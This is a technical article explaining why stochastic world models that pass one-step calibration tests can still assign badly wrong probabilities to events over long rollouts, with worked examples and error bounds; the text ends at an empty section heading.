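# One-step calibration and trajectory-level accuracy in stochastic world models

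## World models, rollouts and calibrated forecasts

A world model takes the current state of a system and an action, and gives a probability distribution over the next state. The system might be a robot arm and the table in front of it, a road junction, or the atmosphere. Engineers train the model on recorded data, then run it forward by sampling a next state, feeding it back in as the current state, and repeating. Each run is a simulated future, and engineers can use a few thousand runs to estimate the probability of an event such as a collision within the next 1,000 steps.

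That probability may be unreliable even if the model forecasts single steps well. Statisticians have good tests for single-step forecasts, but a model can pass them all and still assign badly wrong probabilities to events hundreds of steps away. To see how this is possible, we need to know what a simulated future consists of and what the single-step tests check.

### From one step to a trajectory

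Here, q(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the model gives to the next state s′ when the current state is s and the action is a, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability in the real system. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is, and the term also covers models that return a single predicted state with no probabilities. Stochastic world models, though, have a conditional distribution in common. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the model as a joint distribution over the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the current state and action. Where sensors show only part of the system, the "state" is a summary that the model computes from the history of observations and actions.

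The smallest useful example has two states, wet and dry, and no actions. Suppose rain falls on 70% of the days that follow a wet day and 10% of the days that follow a dry one, and the model's probabilities match these exactly. Today is dry, so the model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.1. The simulation then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts the day as wet if the number is below the model's probability of rain. The first draw is 0.06, so day one is wet. The model takes this simulated wet day as its next input and returns 0.7. The next draw, 0.52, makes day two wet as well, and a draw of 0.88 makes day three dry. This simulated trajectory (wet, wet, dry) is a rollout, and its horizon, T, is three steps. In a system with actions, a rule called a policy chooses an action based on the current state before each draw.

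The probability that the model produces this particular rollout is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.021. In general, for a given starting state and a given sequence of actions,

Q(s₁, …, s_T | s₀) = q(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × q(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × q(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}).

Q is the model's trajectory distribution, the joint distribution over the whole sequence of states up to the horizon. The real system's trajectory distribution, P, is built from p in the same way that Q is built from q. (If the real system depends on more than the current state, each factor conditions on the full history.) If q equals p at every state and action that can arise, then Q equals P, and every probability estimated from the rollouts is right apart from sampling noise. If 200 of 10,000 rollouts end in a collision, the estimate is 2% with a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. More rollouts will shrink the standard error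 but won't correct an error in q.

The usual measure of the gap between two distributions is the total variation distance, the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. If the model gave a 25% chance of rain after a wet day and the true chance were 70%, the distance for that forecast would be 0.45. The same measure applies to P and Q, where an event is a set of whole trajectories. If the distance between them is 0.05, the modelled probability of every event within the horizon is within five percentage points of the real one.

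### What rollouts are for

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and reward, and rollouts let the policy practice with fewer trials in the real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies inside a learned model and then transferred them to the actual task. The Dreamer family of agents learns almost entirely from imagined trajectories. These are often short; DreamerV3 trains on 15-step rollouts, according to Zidan and colleagues.

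Evaluating robot policies requires much longer rollouts. Testing on hardware ties up the robot and requires a person to watch it, which *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes as the main bottleneck on progress in robot policies. Researchers are therefore interested in running the policy inside a video model instead. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a video world model generates what the robot would see, and a second model scores the resulting clip for progress on the task. Developers of autonomous driving systems have similar reasons to simulate. GAIA-1, a generative driving model, has 9 billion parameters and was trained on 4,700 hours of road footage. Machine-learned weather models simulate the atmosphere in steps of several hours, and forecasters estimate probabilities from a set of sampled runs.

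*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls for engineers to combine learned models with control theory or formal verification, so that predictions carry mathematical guarantees. If engineers use a learned world model Q to prove that a system "never enters a forbidden state within 1,000 steps", the proof is about Q. It holds for the real system P only to the extent that Q matches P.

### Calibration

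*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) explains calibration with a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days when the forecast was close to 30%, and the frequency of rain also matches every other probability the forecaster uses.

Continuous quantities such as temperature, position and speed need a different check, because the forecast is a probability distribution over a range of values. The standard one is the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the model's cumulative probability at the value that occurred. If a model gives a 12% chance that tomorrow's high will be 14 degrees or lower, and the high is exactly 14, the PIT value for that day is 0.12. For a calibrated forecaster, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them in each tenth of the range.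 If they pile up at both ends, the forecast distributions are too narrow and outcomes fall in their tails too often; if they cluster in the middle, the distributions are too wide. For one-step-ahead forecasts in a time series, testers also check that the PIT values are independent of each other.

The meaning of "calibration" varies across literatures. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that work on conformal prediction, a method for putting guaranteed error bars on any predictor, uses the word for average coverage, which has no direct link to PIT calibration.

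### Sharpness, and being right in each state

In the two-state climate above, a quarter of all days are wet, so a forecaster who says "25%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, as Dawid noted of anyone who always quotes the long-run rate. A forecaster who says 70% after wet days and 10% after dry ones is also perfectly calibrated. The two forecasters differ partly in sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast distributions are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters should aim for as much sharpness as calibration allows.

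But the 25% forecast is worse than vague, because it never matches the chance of rain implied by the previous day's weather. It is 45 points too low after rain and 15 points too high after a dry day. Dry days are three times as common as wet ones, so the two errors cancel exactly when we compare 25% with the observed rate of rain across all days.

A calibrated forecast can still be in error if it ignores available information. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) argues that calibrated forecasts of different sharpness differ only in the information behind them. Someone who cannot find out whether it rained yesterday should say 25%, but a world model receives the current state as input. Missing information also cannot explain every case. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts in which the outcome comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that varies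 randomly from case to case. The ideal forecaster issues that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the mean and always issues the same wider distribution. An "unfocused" forecaster knows the mean but issues an even mixture of the correct distribution and a copy of it shifted one unit up or down at random. All three produce flat PIT histograms, although the unfocused forecaster gives a wrong distribution every time despite having the relevant information.

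A stronger property than calibration is that q(· | s, a) equals p(· | s, a) for every state and action. This is the property that makes Q equal P. It implies calibration, but a calibrated model may not have it.

Testing calibration on subsets of days can reveal some errors that cancel in the overall average. Dawid's theorem covers any subset chosen using only information available before the forecast, and his example is the days that follow a wet day. It rains on 70% of those days, so the test exposes our 25% forecaster. With only two states, testing the days after each one is enough to find every such error. Camera images never repeat a state, so a tester has to pool cases that differ, and errors can cancel within the pool. Gneiting and colleagues state plainly that the true distribution behind each outcome remains hypothetical in practice, and the tester sees only one draw from it.

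### Real history in, or the model's own samples in

In a one-step test, the tester works through a recording of the real system. At each point, the tester gives the model the real history so far, takes one predictive distribution, compares it with what happened next, and moves on to the next real state. One-step calibration means that the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies in this test. Machine-learning researchers call this use of real history teacher forcing, and most also train their models this way.

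Under teacher forcing, recorded data replaces the model's prediction after each step, so errors do not carry over to the next. A test on 1,000 consecutive transitions is therefore 1,000 one-step tests, and is little evidence of how the model would perform in a single run of 1,000 steps. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) shows formally that if the statistics of the process do not change over time, the teacher-forced error is the same at every horizon, so it cannot be used to judge how well a rollout performs.

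In a rollout, every prediction after the first starts from a state the model generated, so the hundredth starts from a state produced by 99 successive samples. *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals* (2026) explains that a one-step likelihood scores transitions from states in the data, while a rollout visits the model's own distribution of states, which shifts as the run goes on and may leave the region the data cover. Using a policy to choose actions during the rollout adds another source of error. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes the usual set-up for robots, in which the policy chooses actions based on the generated images. If the model draws a cup two centimetres too far to the left, the error affects both the next image and where the gripper goes.

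For a stochastic system, the fair comparison is between the distributions Q and P, not between a rollout and a recording from the same starting point, because two runs of the real system would also differ. *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals* notes that in chaotic systems, even without randomness at each step, two trajectories can separate while both obey the correct dynamics.

### Adequate for a purpose

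No learned model will have Q exactly equal to P, and few uses need it to. Trajectory-level adequacy is how closely the model's trajectory distribution matches the real one for the events or quantities that the intended use depends on, so a model that is adequate for one use may be useless for another.

*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that success rates predicted inside video models help to rank policies even though they do not always match real success rates. Suppose policy A really succeeds 80% of the time and policy B 60%, but the model predicts 55% and 40%. The model ranks the policies correctly, but its predicted failure rate for A is 45%, which would mislead anyone who needs to know whether A fails less than a quarter of the time. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) sets the standard at rollouts reliable enough for "ranking, selection, and rejection". Rejection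 is a stricter requirement than ranking because it usually means comparing a policy's failure rate with a fixed limit.

The distribution a model must get right also depends on the event being forecast. A forecast of the temperature on day ten depends only on the distribution of states at that step, but the probability of never entering a forbidden state within 1,000 steps depends on the joint distribution of states across all those steps, and often on rare trajectories that contribute almost nothing to an average score. What counts as a sufficient state can also change with the question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

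### How current reviews describe the problem

The 2026 reviews agree that world models fail on long rollouts. Zidan and colleagues call long-horizon consistency the field's most significant technical bottleneck, but they discuss it mostly in terms of accuracy. They sort current metrics into four families: visual quality, task performance, temporal consistency and prediction accuracy. None of these measures whether events that the model gives a 3% probability happen 3% of the time. The closest is the Fréchet video distance, which compares the distribution of generated clips with that of real ones. However, it relies on the features of a video classifier and gives more weight to the quality of single frames than to consistency over time. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), a benchmark with a section on long-horizon forecasts, requires rollouts to stay visually faithful, dynamically plausible and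 consistent. A model that only ever showed the most likely future could do very well on these criteria.

Papers on world models discuss calibration mainly as a goal. Zidan and colleagues call calibrated prediction over hundreds or thousands of steps a critical open problem in their discussion of compounding error, the growth of error when predictions start from earlier errors. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls for errors that stay bounded and calibrated over the horizons that planning requires, and lists uncertainty calibration among the important metrics for safety-critical settings. Wang and colleagues go a little further by listing rollout error and miscalibration as separate failures of the same stage of a system. They also warn that better calibration is evidence of safer planning but does not prove it.

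The benchmark *CaliBench* (2026) tests whether video models produce random outcomes with the correct probabilities. It has the models generate the same scene many times, in settings where the correct odds are known, and measures the total variation distance between those odds and the distribution of outcomes in the videos. It does not evaluate the full trajectories.

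## Why a model can be calibrated at every step and wrong over the trajectory

A model can pass a one-step calibration test and still have the wrong trajectory distribution, even if the test is sound and uses unlimited data. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its one-step probabilities, taken in order, so errors that cancel in the test need not cancel in the product. Two examples that can be solved exactly show how this happens.

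### A machine that stays broken

A machine is either normal or degraded. At each step, a normal machine degrades with probability 0.01 and a degraded one recovers with probability 0.09. In the long run, the machine is degraded 10% of the time, because at that share it degrades as often as it recovers (0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1 × 0.09).

A model that gives "degraded" a probability of 10% at every step, whatever the current state, is calibrated because the machine is degraded on 10% of steps. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) warn in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such a transition model may be calibrated but useless.

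Suppose we watch the machine for 20 steps, starting at a random moment. It stays normal throughout with probability 0.9 × 0.99¹⁹, or 74%. The model draws each step independently, so in the model the same event has probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%.

| Over 20 steps | Real machine | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of degraded steps | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| No degraded step | 74% | 12% |
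| All 20 steps degraded | 1.7% | 10⁻²⁰ |

The model produces the right number of degraded steps but groups them into breakdowns incorrectly. Real breakdowns are rare and last 11 steps on average, whereas those in rollouts are ten times as frequent and last 1.1 steps. The probabilities in the "no degraded step" row differ by 0.62, so the total variation distance between the real and modeled trajectory distributions is at least 0.62.

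The model overestimates the risk of some events and underestimates the risk of others. An operator who cannot tolerate any degraded step would estimate a risk of 88% when the actual risk is 26%. An operator whose backup system lasts 19 steps would conclude that there is no risk when it is actually 1.7%. Raising or lowering the 10% would improve one estimate and worsen the other.

Malik and colleagues prove that, for discrete states, a calibrated model still gives the correct average value of a policy, where value means the discounted sum of rewards collected state by state. The first row of the table shows an undiscounted version of this. If each degraded step carries a penalty of one unit, the expected total penalty is two units in both columns. This holds because an expected sum depends only on how often each state occurs at each step, not on the order of the states.

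The theorem also averages over starting states drawn from the long-run distribution. The expected number of degraded steps in the next 20 is 1.2 if the machine is known to be normal now and 9.1 if it is known to be degraded. The model gives 2 in both cases, which would be a poor basis for deciding when to send a technician.

Better calibration can still help in practice. In one experiment, Malik and colleagues planned orders of perishable goods, using data from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain and simulating five steps ahead. Recalibrating the demand model cut the total of wasted and missing units from 20,506 to 16,793. But this total adds up the waste and shortages at each step over a short horizon, and the theorem gives us reason to expect a benefit in that case. We can infer little from it about the probability of a long outage.

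### A pull towards the average that is slightly too strong

The first model ignores the current state, so anyone who looked at its forecasts would be suspicious. The second uses the state and looks almost right. Let x be the temperature of a tank, in degrees above or below its set point. The real system follows

x′ = 0.99x + e,

where e is fresh normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is x′ = 0.95x plus normal noise with variance 1.0804.

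In the long run the real variance v has to satisfy v = 0.99²v + 1, which gives v = 50.25 and a standard deviation of 7.09 degrees. Suppose a tester draws transitions from this long-run regime and computes the PIT of each. The model's mean forecast is 0.95x, so its error is

x′ − 0.95x = 0.04x + e.

Here x and e are independent and normal, so their combination is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 0.0016 × 50.25 + 1 = 1.0804. This equals the model's noise variance, so the PIT is exactly uniform. No PIT histogram can reveal the model's error, however large the sample.

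Ordinary practice produces the noise variance of 1.0804. An engineer who settled on 0.95 and then fitted the noise to the data would arrive at it. So would an engineer who began with a variance of 1, saw that the PIT values piled up at both ends, and recalibrated. Recalibration estimates how the PIT values depart from uniformity and corrects the forecasts accordingly. Here it raises the variance to 1.0804 and leaves the 0.95 unchanged.

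In a rollout, the model's variance settles where v = 0.95²v + 1.0804. This gives a standard deviation of 3.33 degrees, less than half the real system's. If the tank must stay within 15 degrees of its set point, the real system is outside that limit 3.4% of the time, but the model predicts about 7 times in a million, which is too low by a factor of about 5,000.

The model's single-step forecasts are slightly too wide, with a standard deviation of 1.04 compared with 1 under the true dynamics. Over many steps, however, its forecasts become badly overconfident. Starting from x = 0, their spread is 2.7 degrees after ten steps, when the true spread is 3.0, and 3.3 degrees after fifty steps, when the true spread is 5.6. The next section covers how fast such gaps can grow in general.

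The model pulls the system towards the set point of zero by 5% per step, while the real pull is 1%. From 15 degrees, the real system moves on average to 14.85, but the model predicts a mean of 14.25. At −15 degrees the error is the same size with the opposite sign, so the two cancel when the tester pools all the transitions, and the model's extra noise accounts for the remaining scatter. The errors do not cancel in a rollout, because the excess pull is always towards the set point, so simulated trajectories stay closer to safety than the real system does.

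Testing on subsets, as Dawid's theorem allows, would reveal the problem. If the tester keeps only the transitions that start more than 7 degrees above the set point, about two-thirds of the outcomes land above the model's median. This subset is easy to think of when there is only one variable, but with camera images the tester would have to guess which feature to sort by.

### Other senses of calibration

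One response is that a uniform PIT is too weak a standard. Gneiting and colleagues call a uniform PIT probabilistic calibration and distinguish it from two other kinds. Marginal calibration requires the average of the forecast distributions to equal the overall distribution of outcomes. Exceedance calibration matches a threshold, for each forecast, to the value that has the same cumulative probability under the true distribution as the threshold has under the forecast, and requires these values to average to the threshold. A forecaster can have any combination of the three.

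A model is marginally calibrated if its one-step forecasts, averaged over the states the real system visits, match the real long-run distribution. A rollout that starts in that distribution then stays in it, which is why the machine model has the right share of degraded steps. The tank model narrowly fails this condition. Its averaged forecast distribution has a standard deviation of 6.81 instead of 7.09, and the two cumulative distributions never differ by more than about one percentage point. Repeating this small loss of spread at every step shrinks the long-run standard deviation to 3.33.

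Even a perfect match in this sense says nothing about the order of states. Gneiting and colleagues describe a "sign-biased" forecaster who gets the size of the mean right and its sign wrong, and who is nevertheless both marginally and exceedance calibrated. The counterpart for the tank is a model that predicts −0.99x in place of 0.99x. Its rollouts have exactly the right long-run distribution, and a hot tank in them turns cold at the next step and hot again at the one after. (A PIT histogram would catch this one.)

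Gneiting and colleagues suspected that a forecaster could have all three kinds of calibration at once and still be wrong, but they knew of no example. They conjectured that if all three held on many subsequences of the data as well as overall, the forecasts would have to approach the true distributions. This condition is hard to test, partly because exceedance calibration has no obvious counterpart that can be computed from data. An older result gives a more practical condition.

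### Uniform and independent

Rosenblatt's *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* (1952) shows how to turn any continuous joint distribution into independent uniform numbers. Applied to a trajectory x₁, x₂, …, x_T with a known start, the recipe is

z₁ = F₁(x₁), z₂ = F₂(x₂ | x₁), …, z_T = F_T(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

where each F is the cumulative probability of the next value given all the earlier ones. If the trajectory really comes from the joint distribution behind these conditionals, then z₁ to z_T are independent and uniform on 0 to 1. The proof is short. Given any particular past, z_t is the PIT of a correct forecast and so is uniform. Because it has this same distribution whatever the past was, it is independent of the past, and so of all the earlier z values.

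These z values are the PITs from a one-step test. Running one-step tests along a full recording therefore transforms the whole trajectory, and this loses no information about the joint distribution if the tester keeps the values in order. Pournaderi (2026), in *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests*, notes that the transformation can be inverted whenever the conditional distributions are strictly increasing. The inverse is a rollout in which each next state is the quantile of the forecast given by a uniform number.

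If the PITs of the real system are independent and uniform, then feeding independent uniform numbers through the model therefore reproduces the real trajectory distribution, and Q equals P. Rosenblatt treated testing the transformed values as "equivalent" to testing the original distribution. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) proves that, for sequential forecasts, the PITs are independent and uniform if and only if every forecast is the true distribution given all past observations. The result also holds for discrete outcomes if the tester randomizes the PIT.

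So one-step tests can establish trajectory-level correctness in principle, but the usual practice of checking only uniformity is not enough. In the tank model, successive errors share the term 0.04x, and x changes slowly, so a positive error tends to be followed by another. The correlation between one error and the next is 0.11, which can be detected only if the transitions are kept in order, however many there are. A correlation estimated from n independent values has a standard error of about 1/√n, so 0.11 is roughly two standard errors with 300 transitions and three and a half with 1,000.

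The machine model fails in the same way. Because its outcomes are discrete, the tester draws the PIT at random between 0 and 0.9 when the machine is normal, and between 0.9 and 1 when it is degraded. The results are uniform, but neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.24.

Test sets in machine learning are often shuffled collections of separate transitions. Malik and colleagues define calibration by treating each combination of state, action and next state as an independent draw, so the order of the data does not affect whether a model is calibrated.

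### The test in use

Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, turned Rosenblatt's result into a method for forecasters. They recommend checking uniformity with a histogram of the PITs, and independence with plots of autocorrelation (the correlation of a series with its own earlier values). They recommend these plots for the PITs' deviations from their mean and for the second, third and fourth powers of those deviations.

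They tested this on 8,000 simulated asset returns whose volatility rises and falls over time, as in real markets. They used the first half to fit four forecasts and the second half to judge them. The first forecast, a standard normal distribution issued every day, failed both checks. The second issued the overall distribution of past returns every day. Its histogram was almost perfect, but the squared deviations were strongly autocorrelated because calm and turbulent days cluster. The third tracked volatility correctly but assumed normal noise when the true noise had fatter tails. It passed the independence check, but its histogram was visibly uneven. Only the fourth, which had the correct form for both volatility and noise, passed both checks. The second and third forecasts show that a model can pass either check and fail the other.

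The powers matter because volatility clustering leaves the PIT's ordinary autocorrelation near zero. A forecast that is too narrow today produces a PIT near 0 or 1, and tomorrow's PIT is as likely to be at the opposite end as at the same one. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) applies several tests of uniformity but only one test of independence, based on the ordinary PIT autocorrelations at lags of one to four steps. The second forecast of Diebold and colleagues could well pass that test.

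The word "complete" has two meanings here. According to the same paper, Mitchell and Wallis call uniformity and independence together "complete calibration". Gneiting and colleagues use "complete" for calibration that holds on every subsequence.

A large error over the trajectory can also occur when the dependence between successive errors is weak. Suppose the tank model used 0.98 instead of 0.95, with the noise refitted to a variance of 1.005. The correlation between successive errors drops to 0.015, and a test would need about 18,000 transitions for a correlation that small to reach two standard errors. The model still understates the time spent beyond 15 degrees by a factor of about twelve (0.29% against 3.4%). Comparing the errors directly with the current temperature would need far less data, but only a tester who already suspected the pull towards the set point would think of it. Independence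 involves an unlimited number of conditions, so any finite set of tests checks only a few of them.

### Where independent, uniform PITs are not enough

Good PITs are equivalent to a correct joint distribution only when the forecasts are based on past observations alone. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* notes that the equivalence fails once forecasts use any other information, even if it is irrelevant to the outcome. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) makes a similar point about side information, and tests calibration only as a necessary condition.

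This matters for world models because they also receive actions. Suppose that the direction of the random shift in the "unfocused" forecaster of Gneiting and colleagues is now an action. At each step, a controller turns a dial up or down, choosing by coin flip while the data are collected. The dial has no effect, but the model gives a 50% probability that it moves the temperature by one degree in the direction it is turned. The model's PITs are still uniform and independent, because the errors for "up" and "down" cancel.

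If a policy then turns the dial up at every step, the model adds half a degree per step on average. With the tank's true persistence of 0.99, the mean temperature in the rollouts settles at 0.5/0.01 = 50 degrees above the set point. In the real tank, the mean stays at the set point. The tester can find the fault by averaging the PITs separately for each action. They average 0.37 after "up" and 0.63 after "down", when both should average 0.5.

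Wallis, in *Evaluating density forecasts*, replied to Gneiting and colleagues that their example has some unrealistic features. That may be fair for economic forecasting, where forecasters don't add the result of a coin flip to an inflation forecast. The objection is weaker for robot data, because engineers often randomise actions so that the model sees a wide variety of them.

When a state has many components, applying Rosenblatt's method within a single time step requires the tester to put them in some order and condition each on the ones before it. Checking each component separately is easier, but it can miss errors in how the components vary together, just as checking each time step separately can miss errors in the trajectory. In their robotics experiments, Malik and colleagues recalibrated each component separately, which cannot correct a wrong correlation between components.

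Pournaderi gives an example with two standard normal readings whose correlation is 0.9. If the first reading is 2, the second should be near 1.8, so the observation (2, 0) is very unusual. Only about 3 in 100,000 draws from the true distribution are as unlikely. A model that treats the readings as independent is perfectly calibrated on each, but about 13.5% of its samples lie at least as far out as (2, 0).

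The order of the components affects how a fault shows up. The second PIT is 0.000018 when the first reading is taken first and 0.999998 when the order is reversed. A test that flags only unusually small values therefore catches the anomaly in the first order but misses it in the reverse order. To address this, Pournaderi uses many random orders and pools the evidence.

### Hidden state

The models so far have given wrong probabilities for some states or actions. A model can also give the correct probabilities for every input and still be wrong over sequences, if the input leaves out something that persists from one step to the next.

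The machine described earlier degrades with probability 0.01 and recovers with probability 0.09 at each step. Suppose that nobody can observe its condition directly, and the only sign of it is a warning light. The light comes on at random in half of the steps when the machine is degraded, and never when it is normal. After a step with the light on, the chance that it is on again in the next step is 0.91 × 0.5, or 45.5%. After a step with the light off, the chance is 2.9%.

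A model that uses only the latest reading and gives these two probabilities is correct for each reading. Testing the steps after each reading separately was enough to find every error in the two-state climate, but it finds no errors here, however much data is used.

Suppose the light comes on and then goes off. The machine was certainly degraded a moment ago and probably still is, so the true chance that the light comes on next is 38%. The model does not use the earlier reading and gives 2.9%. This error also affects the probabilities of longer events. The true probability that the light stays off for 20 steps is 77%, but in rollouts it is 55%. The simulated returns of Diebold and colleagues have a similar structure, because current volatility depends on the whole history of returns and the latest return reveals only part of it.

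PITs computed along the recording expose the problem, because the theorem compares each forecast with the truth given all past observations, including those the model never received. In this example, consecutive errors have a correlation of about −0.1.

A longer memory helps, but a model with a fixed window can fail in the same way one step further back. A model that uses the last two readings and has learned the correct probability for each pair gives a 1.8% chance that the light comes on next after two steps off. But if the light has been off for exactly three steps, the true chance is 18%.

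## How far a per-step error can grow over a horizon

Mathematicians have proved several upper limits on how large the error over a whole trajectory can become when the error at each step is small. These limits grow in proportion to the horizon, with its square root, or exponentially, depending on how they measure the one-step error and what they want to predict.

### Overlap between trajectory distributions

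Suppose the total variation distance between the model's forecast and the true distribution is at most ε for every state and action. The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. For the earlier rain forecast of 25% against a true chance of 70%, the overlap is 0.25 for rain plus 0.30 for no rain, or 0.55, and the distance is 0.45. Overlap and distance always add up to 1, an identity that Kontorovich (2024) uses throughout *On the tensorization of the variational distance*. The one-step overlap is therefore at least 1 − ε for every state and action.

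Each trajectory's probability is a product of one-step probabilities, and the smaller of two products is never less than the product of the smaller factors. We can therefore get a lower limit on the overlap of the trajectory distributions by multiplying the smaller factors along each trajectory and adding up the results. Adding over the possible final states first gives a factor of at least 1 − ε, whatever came before. The state before that gives another such factor, and so on back to the start. After T steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)^T, so the distance between P and Q is at most

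1 − (1 − ε)^T.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the same limit for the distribution of the state at a given step and gives an example that reaches it. (The paper uses the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance, so its ε_T/2 is ε here.) In the example, the real system has two states and always stays in the one it starts in. The model is correct about the second state, but in the first it has a probability ε of moving to the second at each step. If both start in the first state, the real system is certain to be there after T steps, while the model is still there with probability (1 − ε)^T.

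Suppose the second state is forbidden and ε = 0.001. The model predicts a 9.5% risk of entering it over 100 steps and a 63% risk over 1,000 steps, but the true risk is zero. If we swap the model and the real system, the model predicts zero risk over 1,000 steps when the true risk is 63%. The error grows almost in proportion to the horizon at first, then levels off as the remaining overlap between the two trajectory distributions shrinks toward zero.

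### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning has an older result of this kind, the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It bounds the error in a policy's value when each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t. If the model's rewards are correct and its one-step distance is at most ε, the error in value is at most γε/(1 − γ)².

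With γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.001, that limit is 999. The largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 1,000, so the lemma rules out almost nothing. With ε = 0.002, the limit is 1,998, which is above the largest possible value, so the lemma rules out nothing.

Lobel and Parr trace the problem to the usual proof, which compares values at successive steps. It allows the model to misplace another ε of probability at every step, however much it has already misplaced, so the total soon exceeds 100%. In the overlap argument, the model can only lose probability that it still shares with the real system. This gives a limit of about 500 when ε = 0.001, and the two-state example reaches it exactly. The older lemma is the best linear approximation to this limit near zero error, so it remains useful when ε is much smaller than 1 − γ.

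For T steps without discounting, the older limit becomes εT(T − 1)/2. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "horizon-squared compounding error". The limit grows with the square of the horizon because value is a sum of rewards, and a wrong transition at step 10 of 1,000 can change the 990 rewards that follow. The error in the probability of a single event does not grow this way.

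### Averages along real trajectories

Few models could satisfy an error limit in every state. A model of a road junction that is excellent in dry weather but useless in snow has an ε close to 1, even if it never snows there.

*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) includes a lemma that replaces the worst case with an average. It concerns two joint distributions of a pair of variables. The distance between them is at most the distance between the distributions of the first variable, plus the expected distance between the conditional distributions of the second. Applying this once per step gives

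TV(P, Q) ≤ the sum over all T steps of E_P[ TV(p(· | s, a), q(· | s, a)) ],

where TV is total variation distance and E_P is an average over the states and actions in real trajectories. Snow now counts only as often as it falls.

This limit doesn't depend on how the model behaves in states that only its rollouts reach. To reach such a state, a rollout must take a transition that the model makes more likely than the real system does. The sum already counts that error, and what the model does afterwards can't reduce the overlap a second time.

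The limit depends on the total error, not on how evenly it is spread across steps. Suppose a machine passes through a warm-up state once, at the start of a 1,000-step run. The model's forecast is off by 0.5 in that state and exact at every other step. The average error per step is 0.0005, but the errors sum to 0.5, which is also the true distance between the trajectory distributions.

The real trajectories in this average must come from the same policy as the rollouts. When the real data come from an older policy, *When to Trust Your Model* adds the distance between the two policies to the model's error at each step. If the model is off by at most 0.001 per step and the policies differ by at most 0.01 in any state, the state distributions after 50 steps can differ by up to 50 × 0.011 = 0.55, of which 0.50 comes from the change of policy.

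In practice, a tester cannot compute these one-step distances, because each real state yields only one outcome.

### Log loss adds up exactly

The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to what happened (or the probability density, for a continuous quantity). It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true distribution. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss, and the excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

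KL(p‖q) = the sum over outcomes of p × log(p/q).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Since a trajectory's probability is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence between the trajectory distributions splits into one term per step:

KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all T steps of E_P[ KL(p(· | history), q(· | history)) ].

This chain rule is an equality, and Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) base the analysis in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* on it. Each average is over real histories, which are what a teacher-forced test gives the model. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) show in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* that the average excess log loss per step is the joint divergence divided by T, which is the same fact rearranged. So a one-step test can measure the gap between whole trajectory distributions if it scores forecasts with log loss.

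Pinsker's inequality turns this divergence into a statement about probabilities. It says that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). If the excess log loss is ε nats per step, the distance between P and Q is therefore at most

√(Tε/2).

With ε = 0.001 nats, this bound is 0.22 at T = 100 and 0.71 at T = 1,000. At T = 2,000 it reaches 1 and becomes vacuous. We have to add up the divergences before applying Pinsker's inequality. Applying it to each step first gives a distance of up to 0.022 per step, which adds up to 22 over 1,000 steps.

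Low excess log loss limits the trajectory error because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Errors in different states therefore can't cancel the way they can in a calibration test, as happened with the tank and machine models in the previous section. The tank model's excess log loss is ½ log 1.0804, or 0.039 nats per step, so the limit on its trajectory error reaches 1 after 52 steps. The machine model's excess is 0.24 nats per step.

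However, a tester cannot observe the excess directly, because the measured log loss also includes the unavoidable loss from randomness in the system. The tank model's expected loss is 1.458 nats per step, of which 1.419 is unavoidable, but someone who knows only the total cannot tell how much of it is excess. Braverman and colleagues therefore treat ε as unknown. If two models are tested on the same data, the difference in their losses estimates the difference in their joint divergences. This indicates which model is closer to the real system, but not how close it is.

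Finite test data can also miss rare errors. Suppose the real system enters a forbidden state with probability 0.001 at each step, but the model gives this a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, and the first such event in the test data produces an infinite loss. But 500 transitions have a 61% chance of containing no such event, in which case the model gets a better score than the true probabilities would.

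### Rare and common errors

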